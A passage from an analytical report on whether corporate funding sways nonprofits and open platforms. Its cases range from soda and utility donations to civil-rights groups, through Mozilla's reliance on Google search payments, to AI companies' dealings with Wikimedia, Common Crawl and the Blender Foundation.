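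New York City's limit on sugary-drink sizes was unfair, though, because a corner shop could not sell a 20-ounce soda while a nearby 7-Eleven could sell a 32-ounce one. Several members of the city council's Black, Latino and Asian Caucus opposed the limit, as did 60 per cent of New Yorkers polled. The judge who struck it down in March 2013 objected to its loopholes and unequal reach, as Peltz (2013) reported in *Judge strikes down NYC sugary-drinks size rule*. On appeal, judges found that the Board of Health had exceeded its authority, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had filed briefs in the case.

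The evidence best fits a selection effect, in which the groups already held the view, plus practical help from a law firm close to Coca-Cola, which turned that view into a court filing. It doesn't show how the groups came to hold the view, and a recipient can sincerely hold an opinion that it formed from a funder's information. A spokeswoman for another group with soda sponsors, the United States Hispanic Leadership Institute, told The New York Times that it had not studied soda taxes extensively before opposing them, but had access to research through its partnerships with PepsiCo.

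### Utilities and NAACP chapters

Evidence of a bargain is much stronger in Florida. Bertrand and colleagues, citing a New York Times column, report that the NAACP's Florida conference received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power & Light. The donations doubled in 2014, when the company was pressing state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals. That year the conference filed comments supporting the company's position, copied word for word from its lobbying materials. The regulators cited the comments in the ruling that cut the efficiency goals by 90 per cent.

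A civil rights group could have its own reasons to take the utility's side. Poorer customers may pay, through their bills, for solar and efficiency schemes that mainly benefit homeowners, and a chapter with few staff might copy text it agrees with. But the conference's director later made an admission that few recipients make, saying it had been clear that they had to support the utility "if we wanted the money".

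Peabody Coal had often given money to the St Louis branch of the NAACP, but stopped after the branch criticised fossil fuel interests in comments to the federal Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends." A company can influence recipients this way without making any request, because every other branch that hears about the incident learns that criticism can end its funding.

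The NAACP's national office responded in 2019 with a white paper on how energy companies try to win over local chapters, using the St Louis grant as an example. The paper could alert chapters to the pressure, but it did not replace the money they would lose by resisting.

Bertrand and colleagues also describe a Cleveland church whose leader had expressed concerns about a plan by the utility FirstEnergy and whose members had marched against it. In 2016 FirstEnergy's foundation gave the church $100,000, and the same leader became the lead signatory of a letter supporting the plan. The earlier opposition makes it hard to argue that the company simply picked a recipient who already agreed, though the leader may still have changed his mind for other reasons.

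### The Sierra Club and natural gas

Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, one of America's largest environmental groups, accepted more than $26 million from people and subsidiaries connected with the gas company Chesapeake Energy. Most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, and it supported the Beyond Coal campaign against coal-fired power stations, according to Walsh (2012) in *TIME*. Closing coal plants gave Chesapeake an opportunity to sell more gas.

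During those years the Club's national leaders promoted gas as a "bridge" fuel that would replace coal until renewable energy was ready. They wanted to regulate fracking, a method of extracting gas by pumping water and chemicals into rock, but many local members wanted to ban it. After the New York chapter passed a resolution for a ban in 2009, national leaders and staff met its activists and told them not to speak publicly about it, according to *Fracking*, an account by one of the chapter's organisers (Burger, 2012).

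Michael Brune, who became the Sierra Club's director in March 2010, gave the national leadership's account in the Club's *Clean Energy*. Around the time the gifts began, he wrote, the board had accepted that gas might be needed, and the Club and its donors both wanted to move the country away from coal. By 2010 the Club's view of gas had changed. That August the board ended all funding from fossil fuel companies and their executives, and the Club says it turned away a further $30 million. Chesapeake said the two sides had "mutually agreed" to stop, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Clean Energy Gets Dirty*.

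A selection effect plausibly explains how the relationship started. Campaigners who wanted to close coal plants had to say what would replace them, and in 2007 many environmentalists would have answered "gas". The Club later turned down a larger sum than it had accepted, so by August 2010 the gifts no longer controlled its policy.

The money may have delayed the change. The New York chapter had been hearing complaints about fracking since 2008. In November 2009 it sent a delegation to the national board and found that most board members knew little about the subject. Burger says that Brune met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days of starting the job, and that the Club soon removed the phrase "bridge fuel" from its energy policy. A new director might have made these changes anyway, so the speed of the reversal doesn't prove that money had held it back.

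### New America and its critic of Google

New America, a Washington think tank, had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, its parent company's chairman Eric Schmidt, and his family's foundation, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*. The think tank also employed Barry Lynn, whose Open Markets team studied monopolies and often criticised large technology companies.

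On 27 June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Lynn published a statement applauding the decision. Schmidt complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. On 29 June she told Lynn that his team would have to leave, according to The Intercept (2017). She dismissed him on 30 August, the day The New York Times reported the dispute.

In *New America's Response to the New York Times* (2017), Slaughter called the implication that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's refusal to follow standards of openness and collegiality. But Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, said in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) that Slaughter had told Lynn that Schmidt was prepared to withdraw his funding from the whole institution. Google denied that Schmidt had made any such threat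 and said its 2017 funding was unchanged.

Slaughter has a reasonable defence. Lynn had worked at New America for 15 years, and Google's views on monopoly must have been well known throughout that time. New America (2017) pointed out that it had supported his team for another year after an earlier quarrel about funding. Other fellows criticised technology companies freely. One of them, Christine Rosen, resigned over the affair but wrote in *The Do-Not-Think Tank* (Washington Examiner, 2017) that nobody had ever interfered with her work.

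The trouble with this defence is that "collegiality" seems to have included protecting New America's relationship with Google. The earlier quarrel, in June 2016, concerned a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Slaughter asked Lynn why Google had not had more notice, told him he was "imperilling funding for others", and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with the company. Lynn replied that he had told colleagues, and that his team did not normally warn companies about its events.

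At a staff meeting after the dismissal, Slaughter said that basic courtesy required giving funders a "heads-up" about bad news (Cohen, 2018, *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*). If Lynn was fired for breaking a rule that existed partly to keep donors happy, their money affected the decision even if Google never asked for anything.

New America's accounts help explain the anxiety. Companies supplied only 12 per cent of its revenue in 2016, up from 5 per cent in 2014, but the think tank had no endowment, and before 2017 began its managers forecast that its net assets would fall by $11 million. The corporate share may also exclude gifts from Schmidt and his family's foundation.

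Slaughter remained New America's leader after the scandal, until June 2026, according to Princeton University's *Anne-Marie Slaughter*. But the think tank lost some trust among the people whose work gave it its standing. Twenty-five current and former fellows wrote to the board, and in the passage quoted by VICE News they asked for assurance that New America's work was "truly independent".

### A partnership without payment

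The Environmental Defense Fund, an American group, tried to avoid this kind of dependence when it began working with McDonald's in 1990. The two set up a joint task force to reduce waste from the company's restaurants. The Fund took no money from McDonald's, kept the right to publish its own conclusions if the two disagreed, and controlled how the company could use its name. Pollution Probe, the Canadian group that endorsed green groceries in return for a royalty, had not secured a comparable right to publish.

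Within months McDonald's announced that it would replace its foam burger boxes with paper-based wrapping, and in 1991 it adopted a broader plan to reduce and recycle its waste. Activists had already been campaigning against the foam boxes, so the company might have dropped them anyway, and it is as hard to prove that a nonprofit influenced a company as it is to prove the reverse.

If the partnership had gone badly, it could still have hurt the Fund's reputation, though not its income. The Fund also needed other donors to pay its staff while they worked on the project, so a steward with no other income could not copy the arrangement.

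### Requests, timing and secrecy

The evidence in these cases ranges from a recipient's own admission to little more than a change of tone.

| Case | Evidence of a request or condition | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Children's dentists | None | Leaders became more defensive of soft drinks, but formal policy did not change |
| Save the Children | None, and both companies deny one | Possible anticipatory compliance, unproven |
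| New York soda limit | None for the position itself, but Coca-Cola's law firm wrote the brief | Selection effect with practical help |
| NAACP in Florida | The director said support was a condition of the money | Sponsor influence |
| Sierra Club | None from the donor | Selection effect at first, with a possible delay in changing policy |
| New America | An alleged threat, which Google denies, and emails linking Lynn's work to funding | Probable sponsor influence, with or without a threat |

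Even the Florida evidence is a director's recollection of what was understood, not a letter from the company. Written instructions do survive in the case of the Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group run by a Colorado professor, to which Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million. Bertrand and colleagues note that, according to emails, the company's chief health and science officer suggested material for the group's website, advised on who should lead it and edited its mission statement. Coca-Cola was close to running the group, so the case is a poor guide to how a company treats an established nonprofit with its own members and history.

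Exact dates matter a great deal when only timing suggests influence. At Save the Children, the dates indicate that PepsiCo's grant did not buy the retreat, but they leave open the possibility that the talks with Coca-Cola influenced it. In New York, the groups' leaders opposed the soda limit before the last known grant. The dates do not rule out the slower influence of a long relationship in either case.

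Secrecy about a corporate grant can do more damage than the grant itself. Coca-Cola's grants to the NAACP were small enough that Nonprofit Quarterly doubted they could have bought the NAACP's position. The groups could easily have added a sentence to the brief naming the funder of Project HELP. Because they didn't, a respectable argument about small shops looked like a favour to a donor.

The consequences were more serious for the gay rights organisation GLAAD, which endorsed AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile without telling regulators that AT&T funded it. When the press reported the connection, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned.

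The gifts to the Sierra Club were large, so secrecy alone can't explain the loss of trust. But the Club told its members about them only in February 2012, almost 18 months after it had stopped taking them, so it got little credit for refusing the $30 million. Only days before the disclosure, Corporate Crime Reporter had accused it of misleading members about gas money. Burger, who thought the Club's policy had already improved, wrote that it still had "a long way to go to restore trust". Some members had left before they knew about the money. Lisa Wright, who had served on the executive committee of a local group in New York State, resigned in May 2011 because the Club would not oppose fracking outright, according to CounterPunch (2012).

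### Why famous scandals mislead

Journalists have little reason to write about a nonprofit that took a company's money and did not change its decisions. Suppose 100 nonprofits accept gifts from an industry and five change a decision as a result. If reporters expose four of those five and write about one of the other 95, 80 per cent of the published cases involve influence, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

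Some nonprofits have taken a company's money and still criticised its products, though these cases get less attention. Coca-Cola gave the American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, nearly $3 million over six years. The academy still said publicly that sugary drinks contribute to obesity, according to SEJ's *Coke Spends Lavishly on Pediatricians and Dietitians*. It also praised Coca-Cola on its website as a "distinguished" company, so the money may have bought flattery without changing the academy's position on health. The St Louis branch of the NAACP criticised coal despite Peabody's grants, and people know about it only because Peabody retaliated.

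Raymond Fisman, one of the researchers behind *Hall of Mirrors*, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the study was meant to find such patterns in the data as a whole rather than in "really compelling anecdotes". The study found that shared commenting rose 76 per cent after a grant. This figure can't explain any single case, but it doesn't depend on which cases became famous.

Scandals can also understate how common influence is, because some influence leaves nothing to report. The National Council of La Raza, then the largest Latino civil rights organisation in the United States, received more than $10 million in a decade from foundations set up by Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. It took no position on soda taxes, and a senior official told The New York Times that the organisation had never discussed them internally. It may have had little interest in the issue, or it may have avoided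 it because of its funders.

After Lynn's dismissal, a professor with Google funding told a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR about an idea for research on the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. According to the Washington Examiner, the Google money was the reason the professor was not pursuing it.

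## Platforms paid under contract: Mozilla, Wikipedia and Common Crawl

A company that buys a service can make demands that a donor can't. It can specify what it wants, ask for new features and leave when the contract ends. A steward that meets such requests is only fulfilling its contract. The customer's influence becomes a problem when it affects something the steward didn't sell, such as its content rules or what it tells a court.

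A steward's ability to resist pressure from a customer depends on how much it needs that customer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, depends heavily on a single customer. Wikipedia's steward earns only a small share of its income from contracts. Common Crawl, which archives the web, gives its data away, so AI companies that donate to it get the same product as everyone else.

### Mozilla's income from Google

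Open-source developers led by former engineers of the browser company Netscape set up the Mozilla Foundation in 2003. This nonprofit owns Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox and signs its contracts. Google pays the corporation a share of the revenue from Firefox searches to be the browser's default search engine. Mozilla earns more when Firefox users search more with Google, so the two have a common interest even before either asks the other for anything.

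Google's payments make up about 85 per cent of Mozilla's revenue in the United States, according to a court brief by Mozilla (2025). Few stewards depend so heavily on one company. The payments are large, Google can decline to renew them, and Mozilla has had poor experiences with other search engines.

In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine for American users of Firefox, hoping to encourage competition. Users complained and searched less. Many switched to another search engine, and some left Firefox. Yahoo had guaranteed Mozilla a minimum payment, which limited Mozilla's losses. Mozilla ended the agreement in 2017 and returned to Google.

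In an experiment in 2021 and 2022, Mozilla also changed some users' default search engine from Google to Microsoft's Bing. About 35.5 per cent switched away, most of them to Google, and roughly two-thirds of those did so on the first day. The 64.5 per cent who kept Bing searched and clicked on advertisements much less than the people who went back to Google. If Mozilla lost the users who search most, its revenue would therefore fall by far more than their share of all users.

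Mozilla presents this as proof that its users prefer Google by a wide margin. That is probably true of the people who search most. But nearly two-thirds of users kept the search engine Mozilla chose for them, which shows why Google is willing to pay to be the default.

### The fight over search payments

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through its deals with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. The US Justice Department and a group of states then asked him to bar Google for ten years from paying such companies.

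Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that the ban would be an "existential threat" to the business. PYMNTS's *Mozilla CFO Warns Antitrust Remedies Could Doom Firefox* (2025) reported his warning that it could threaten both Firefox and the nonprofit's future.

Mozilla argued that without Google's money it might have to abandon Gecko, its browser engine, which is the code that turns a web page's files into the text, pictures and video on the screen. Apple and Google own the other two main engines, so losing Gecko would give them more control over the technical standards that websites follow. Mozilla also thought a deal with Microsoft would pay much less, because Microsoft would no longer have to outbid Google. Advertising could not easily fill the gap either, since Mozilla accepts only advertising that protects users' privacy.

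Mozilla wanted the court to exempt only independent browsers, whose developers make no devices or operating systems, from the ban on Google's payments. These browsers supplied 2.3 per cent of Google's US search traffic, and the government's own expert estimated that applying the ban to them would move only 0.6 per cent of Google's market share to other search engines. "This is not a prize worth destroying browser competition for," Mozilla wrote in *The future of the web depends on getting this right*.

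In September 2025 the judge rejected the payment ban altogether, going further than Mozilla had asked. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, reasoned that a ban could have "crippling" effects on some distributors and reduce competition and innovation among small browser developers. He wasn't certain this would happen, but thought the risk was "far from small". He also accepted that continued payments would encourage distributors to stay with Google, because it could pay more than its rivals. Heavy investment in AI companies gave him some hope that they could compete anyway, and he was prepared to reconsider a ban if they didn't.

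The ruling did prohibit exclusive deals and require Google to share some search data with competitors. Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported that Mehta's final judgment that December also required Google to renegotiate its default contracts every year. Rivals can now bid each year to be the default search engine in Firefox, but Google can also decide each year to pay Mozilla less or leave. If no rival makes a good offer, the shorter contract will leave Mozilla more exposed to a loss of income.

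In July 2026 the government asked an appeals court to reverse the decision to allow the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argued that without a ban, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, also asked for a ban, according to its announcement *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026).

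Mozilla filed a brief on the other side of this question in August and warned again that it might have to leave the browser market. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Sponsor influence or self-interest

Google's payments affected Mozilla's position at least by giving it income to defend, and any business would object to losing most of its income. It is harder to tell whether Mozilla took Google's side for reasons beyond protecting its own revenue.

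Other companies in the case also defended their income. Opera, a commercial browser developer that Google also pays, told the court that without the money it would struggle to keep investing in products for Americans, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2025). Brave, which makes a browser and sells search results, objected to a different proposal, which would have required Google to supply search results to rivals at cost and so undercut Brave's sales. Mehta agreed with much of Brave's argument. Companies can argue this way to protect their income, without any hidden arrangement with Google.

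Mozilla's users share some of its interest in keeping the payments. Many of Firefox's more than 200 million users chose it because it protects their privacy and doesn't belong to a technology giant, and they would lose if it closed. But they and everyone else could also gain from stronger competition in search, which the payments may hold back. Mozilla's argument that Firefox would suffer without the payments is much stronger than its implied claim that keeping them would leave the public better off overall.

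A better test is how Mozilla behaves when its interests differ from Google's. Its 2025 brief and public statements offer several examples.

| Issue | Google's interest | What Mozilla did |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Google's search data with rivals | Google opposed the government's proposals | Raised no general objection, but asked for strong privacy protection |
| Tracking people across websites | Google sells targeted advertising | Built tools into Firefox that block known trackers |
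| The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop large platforms favouring their own products | The bill would restrict Google | Campaigned for it |
| Google's other products | Criticism could harm their reputation | Criticised YouTube and the privacy labels in Google's app store |

These examples count against the idea that Google controls Mozilla's public positions. So does the switch to Yahoo, though Yahoo's guaranteed payments made it less of a sacrifice than it might seem.

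Mozilla's position on Google's payments has become broader. In 2025 it asked for an exemption for small browsers, which would have protected its income while still allowing a ban on payments to Apple. In 2026 it asked the appeals court to uphold the rejection of the whole ban. It also argued that the remedies had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct", according to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026). Mozilla could have defended its own contract without judging Google's position so generously.

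One innocent explanation is that defending a ruling that already protects Mozilla is simpler than asking an appeals court for a new exemption. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) reported that Mozilla also took no side on the rest of the appeal. Whatever Mozilla intends, an independent browser that prefers Google is useful to Google in court. Google has cited Mozilla's choice of its search engine as evidence that it won customers fairly, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

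Mozilla certified in 2025 that no party's lawyers had written its brief and that nobody else had given money to pay for it. In the New York soda case, by contrast, Coca-Cola's law firm wrote a brief for two civil rights groups. But Mozilla's certificate covers only money intended for the brief, and Mozilla says that search revenue helps fund its advocacy in general.

Anticipatory compliance remains possible. Muhlheim testified that Mozilla had never considered building its own search engine. Cost is enough to explain this, since even Apple decided that building one was too difficult and risky. But a company afraid of offending its main customer would also avoid competing with it, so the testimony fits either explanation.

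Mozilla has some room to make different choices. Its reserves of about $1.4 billion would give it time to adjust if Google left. In August 2026 it also added Startpage, a rival search engine, as a built-in option in five European countries (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). Firefox users were already making more than a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons. But neither the reserves nor Startpage would replace the income from the Google contract for long.

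Mozilla's own interests, which Firefox's users partly shared, explain the evidence better than instructions from Google do. The evidence also shows that a funder may not need to give instructions, since Google's contract made Mozilla a sincere defender of one of the practices the government was trying to stop.

### What Wikipedia sells

Volunteers publish their work on Wikipedia under an open licence that lets anyone copy it, even for profit, so the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, can't sell permission to use it. The foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, instead sells faster and more reliable bulk delivery of the same material.

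In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the Wikimedia Foundation announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as Wikimedia Enterprise partners. It did not disclose the financial terms, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Enterprise also has smaller customers, such as the search engine Ecosia.

Wikimedia Enterprise earned $8.3 million in the financial year 2024–25, almost two and a half times as much as the year before, and spent $4.4 million. Its revenue was 4 per cent of the Wikimedia Foundation's total. If every customer had left and the foundation had closed the service, the foundation would have lost the $3.9 million surplus, about 2 per cent of its total revenue. Mozilla would lose about 85 per cent of its American revenue if it lost Google alone.

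These figures predate the January announcement, so the share may have grown since. The foundation would probably still survive losing any one AI company, so it can refuse a request that Mozilla might find very hard to turn down.

### Why charge AI companies

Companies were already copying Wikipedia without paying for the servers. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that the bandwidth Wikimedia projects used for multimedia downloads grew by 50 per cent from January 2024, and that scraper bots, which copy pages automatically, caused 65 per cent of the most resource-intensive traffic. Bots are expensive to serve because they request obscure pages as well as popular ones. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to readers but has to fetch the rest from its central data centres.

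Meanwhile, after improving its detection of bots that pose as people, the foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. Chatbots and search engines increasingly answer questions with information from Wikipedia, so readers needn't open the site. The loss of visits threatens Wikipedia's future because its donors and editors come from its readers.

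Without Enterprise, small donors would pay for more of the traffic that helps AI companies build commercial products. Charging those companies seems fairer, and it doesn't stop anyone from reading Wikipedia for free. Relying only on generosity has risks too. Khattar and Kostakis point to OpenSSL, software that protects much of the internet's traffic. It relied on roughly $2,000 a year in donations when Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, was disclosed in 2014.

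### Feature requests and critics of Enterprise

An Enterprise customer might ask for cleaner tables, quicker notice of edits or a signal that an article is changing rapidly because of breaking news. Staff can usually meet such requests by changing the delivery service, leaving the content of the articles to the editors. Mozilla's arrangement is different because Google buys a setting inside the product people use.

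Customers' feature requests could still affect Wikipedia indirectly. Suppose several AI companies want every article to follow a stricter format that their software can read more easily. The foundation could build editing tools that favour this format, leaving its engineers less time for the tools that editors had requested. The customers would then have influenced how volunteers work without ordering anyone to change an article. A public record of customers' requests, with the staff time spent on each, would help editors spot this influence.

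Editors have disagreed about Enterprise since the foundation announced it in 2021. Some worried it would commercialise volunteers' work, while others thought large companies should pay their share. The open licence gives objectors little choice about who uses their writing. As Khattar and Kostakis put it, contributors can't allow public uses while refusing corporate ones.

Khattar and Kostakis think the deals come close to enclosure, in which landowners fenced off shared land for private gain. They fear that a platform funded by a few AI companies will start to follow the priorities of "those who can threaten to walk away". They object to secret terms, a small number of customers and too little community oversight, but not to charging for heavy use. Their proposed remedies include capping the share of a platform's budget that comes from any one client.

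Their worry about secrecy is reasonable, but their account has two weaknesses. They say the foundation began pursuing licensing deals only after the bandwidth crisis became unsustainable and Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, urged AI companies to pay in November 2025. By then, Enterprise had been running for four years and had already repaid its start-up costs. Enterprise also provides only 4 per cent of the foundation's revenue, so a threat to walk away is much weaker than they suggest.

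A customer that left could do some further harm by going back to scraping, because the foundation would then have to handle its traffic without receiving its payments. The customer would have to collect and clean the data itself. Both sides therefore have a reason to continue, and neither depends on the other the way Mozilla depends on Google.

### Common Crawl and its donors

Common Crawl is a small nonprofit whose software, CCBot, copies billions of web pages into a free public archive. Researchers use the archive to study the web, and AI companies use it to train models. The New York Times said in a lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, an early language model, according to Press Gazette.

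For about 15 years, Common Crawl relied almost entirely on a family foundation set up by its founder, Gil Elbaz. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic also donated $250,000 each, though they could have downloaded the archive without donating. The donors stood to gain from the archive's survival and, perhaps, from Common Crawl's continued willingness to collect material they wanted.

Most of that material comes from people who never volunteered to contribute to Common Crawl. Some publishers have asked it to remove their pages. The New York Times did so in July 2023, and that November a spokesman said the newspaper was pleased Common Crawl had complied. But two years later, an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner for The Atlantic found many Times articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

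*The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (Reisner, 2025) quotes Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, as saying that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. Skrenta also told Reisner that "the robots are people too" and should be free to "read the books".

Common Crawl denied lying to publishers. It says that its crawler, CCBot, identifies itself, doesn't log in to websites or go behind paywalls, and obeys the standard file in which website owners tell crawlers to stay away. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, it also says that it has always responded to removal requests and made changes "to the extent technically possible", and that nobody there claimed the work was instantaneous or complete.

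The two accounts of paywalls can both be literally true. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor, then use code in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers. A crawler that doesn't run the code receives the full text without logging in. Publishers could prevent this by withholding the text until a reader has paid, but sending it to everyone doesn't mean they agreed to its use.

Common Crawl's answer on removals is less satisfying. Deleting pages from a huge archive may well be slow, but The New York Times had publicly described the request as fulfilled. If it was only partly fulfilled, Common Crawl should have said so. Press Gazette reported that lawyers for DCN, an American publishers' group, later examined whether Common Crawl's assurances amounted to misrepresentation.

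In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance, another publishers' group, accuses Common Crawl of enriching large AI companies at the expense of its original purpose, which was to serve researchers. But Common Crawl was collecting news articles and giving them to everyone long before AI companies donated to it. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, three years before the gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the agreement between Common Crawl and its donors is therefore a selection effect, because the donors chose a nonprofit that was already doing what they wanted.

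The money could still have affected how Common Crawl responded to publishers' objections. Its traditional policy of copying nearly everything became much more controversial once publishers saw the archive as a rival source of their own work. A nonprofit with no AI donors might have put more effort into removals, or it might have defended open access just as stubbornly. Comparing how Common Crawl handled removal requests before and after the donations is a poor test of the money's influence, because many publishers only began to worry about AI training around the time the money arrived.

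### Stack Overflow and the limits of protest

Contributors may have little control over their work once they have licensed it. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a commercial site where programmers answer each other's questions, agreed to supply OpenAI with questions and answers that volunteers had written. Some users protested by deleting or defacing their best-known answers. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the protesters.

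Contributors had already given the company a permanent licence, so disliking a new customer gave them no legal right to withdraw old answers. The site also had a practical reason to restore deleted answers, since their absence would hurt programmers looking for help more than it would hurt OpenAI. But contributors reasonably felt that they had written for other programmers and had never expected the company to sell their work to an AI developer.

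A for-profit company can openly cite its customers' money as a reason to sign such a deal, but a nonprofit has to explain how the deal serves its mission. This gives a nonprofit's contributors a better argument, but not necessarily more control. Wikipedia's editors, for example, license their work permanently, and if one blanked a good article in protest against Enterprise, another would soon restore it.

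Contributors can still refuse to write anything new, but at Stack Overflow that threat was weaker than it might once have been, because many programmers had already started asking chatbots instead. It is also hard to tell how many people left because of the deal and how many no longer needed the site. Blender's users had more success opposing Anthropic's membership, partly because they were objecting to a continuing relationship that the steward could easily end, while Stack Overflow's users were trying to take back answers they had already given away.

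## Platforms and nonprofits that take gifts from AI companies

A platform or nonprofit can change the terms of a gift more easily than those of a contract, because it has promised the donor little or nothing in return. Blender users who objected to a gift from Anthropic got a result in three days.

### Blender's reversal

On 28 April 2026 the Blender Foundation announced that Anthropic was joining its Development Fund as a Corporate Patron, at €240,000 a year. The foundation seems to have expected trouble. According to *AI developer Anthropic becomes Blender's latest Corporate Patron* (Thacker, 2026), it was unusual for the press release to link to the foundation's funding policy. Siddi thanked Anthropic for its support "in these uncertain and divisive times".

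At about the same time, the Blender Lab, the foundation's programme for experimental features, released a connector that lets Anthropic's Claude models look for faults in a Blender scene or change many objects at once. Anthropic promoted it as part of a set of connectors for creative software, including Adobe's. The connector uses an open standard, so it also works with other companies' models, but users saw a donation and a product arrive together from the same company.

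By the next day, social media comments on Anthropic's gift to Blender ranged from "this is a smart move" to "I will never donate to you again". Some users called it "bloody money", according to 80 Level's *Blender CEO On Anthropic Funding*. In *From Blender MCP to 3D-Agent... Anthropic partners with Blender*, a thread on the Blender Artists forum, one user wanted the project to ban all AI output, while another objected only to AI that infringes copyright. Creative Bloq's *Why Claude AI's funding of Blender isn't controversial yet* found the reaction milder than the anger at Adobe's AI plans and noted that some users were already trying the connector. Nobody surveyed Blender's users, so the size of the opposition is unknown.

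Siddi at first defended the deal. On the video programme *Blender Today LIVE*, he said it was "not an AI takeover", and he and his colleague Pablo Vazquez compared it to the support that Meta gives without conditions. He accepted that people had every right to criticise the decision, but asked them to keep donating as individuals because their money helps keep Blender independent.

On 1 May Siddi apologised for not seeking contributors' views before accepting the membership. After talking to the team and several contributors, the foundation had decided to take the money as a single donation, and Anthropic supported the change. Thacker reported that by 4 May Anthropic's logo was no longer on the fund's website.

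The foundation kept the money but gave up the yearly renewals, the logo and the formal contacts that come with membership, so the change was smaller than the word "reversal" suggests. It did not address the complaint that Blender should take nothing from an AI company. People who feared a continuing relationship had more reason to be satisfied, because the foundation's managers no longer had a yearly payment to protect, although they could still hope for another gift.

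Removing the logo takes away a possible sign of endorsement, but it also means visitors can no longer see on the fund's website that Anthropic donated. The Blender Foundation did leave its original announcement online, with a notice explaining the change.

### Trouble over 8 per cent

The foundation's income in 2024 was €3.1 million, more than half of it from individuals, according to Roberts (2025), in *Blender Foundation reports higher donations but warns of low reserves*. Anthropic's €240,000 equals about 8 per cent of that. Blender therefore depended on Anthropic far less than Mozilla depends on Google, and could have lost the membership without much harm. A steward can evidently lose trust by accepting money from a funder it hardly depends on.

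Blender still had good reasons to want the money. It drew almost €74,000 from its reserves in 2024, and those reserves were already below its target of three months' cash. The foundation planned to seek new corporate donors and more small donations, according to 80 Level's *Blender Reports Operating at a Loss in 2024*. Anthropic's payment was more than three times the 2024 shortfall and would have covered about four weeks of spending.

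But the foundation also had to consider its individual donors, who gave at least €1.55 million that year. If the membership had driven away a little over 15 per cent of that income, the foundation would have lost as much as it gained. If the dispute permanently cost the foundation 5 per cent of individual giving, or about €78,000 a year, the loss would exceed a single payment of €240,000 in just over three years. Comments on social media don't show how many people stopped donating, and some who threatened to may never have donated.

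### Why Meta and Google drew less protest

Siddi said he personally saw Anthropic as no different from the other large corporations in the fund, but respected the many people who disagreed. He had a point about consistency, since Google and Meta also develop generative AI and have given money to Blender. So has Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. Thacker notes that Google's and Meta's donations caused controversy too. So Blender's users have long been wary of big companies, and Anthropic's gift angered more of them.

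The most likely reason is that Anthropic sells little except AI. A Blender user may think of Google as a search company and Nvidia as the maker of their graphics card, and can ignore the rest of what these companies do. The connector made Anthropic's link with AI even harder to ignore. Blender's users were also already arguing about AI, because Andrew Price, who makes popular Blender tutorials under the name Blender Guru, had publicly supported generative AI.

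Some artists also have a practical reason to want Blender kept separate from AI. One wrote on the project's developer forum that they show their work in communities that distrust or detest generative AI, and always state that they used none. They would largely have to stop using Blender if they could no longer say this about work made with it. This artist was discussing AI-written code, not Anthropic's gift, but the same worry would make a gift from an AI company more threatening than one from a chipmaker. The worry also fits Kandel and colleagues' finding that members care about what a partnership means for an organisation's identity, and Siddi's apology described Blender as "made by humans for humans".

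The contributors and users who objected clearly influenced the decision about membership. The foundation changed its plan after talking to contributors, and nothing suggests that Anthropic proposed the change. It is less clear whether the money had already affected Blender's product plans. The connector came out alongside the gift, but the Blender Lab may have begun it for its own reasons, since many users want to automate repetitive work. Records of when the Lab started work on the connector and when it first had contact with Anthropic would help settle this.

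### Blender's draft rules on AI

Siddi also promised that Blender would publicly define its position on generative AI, and said that the program had no generative AI features and none planned. Blender's developers have debated the narrower question of whether people may use AI to help write its code. *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, a developer forum discussion started by a developer who posts as brecht, contains two drafts.

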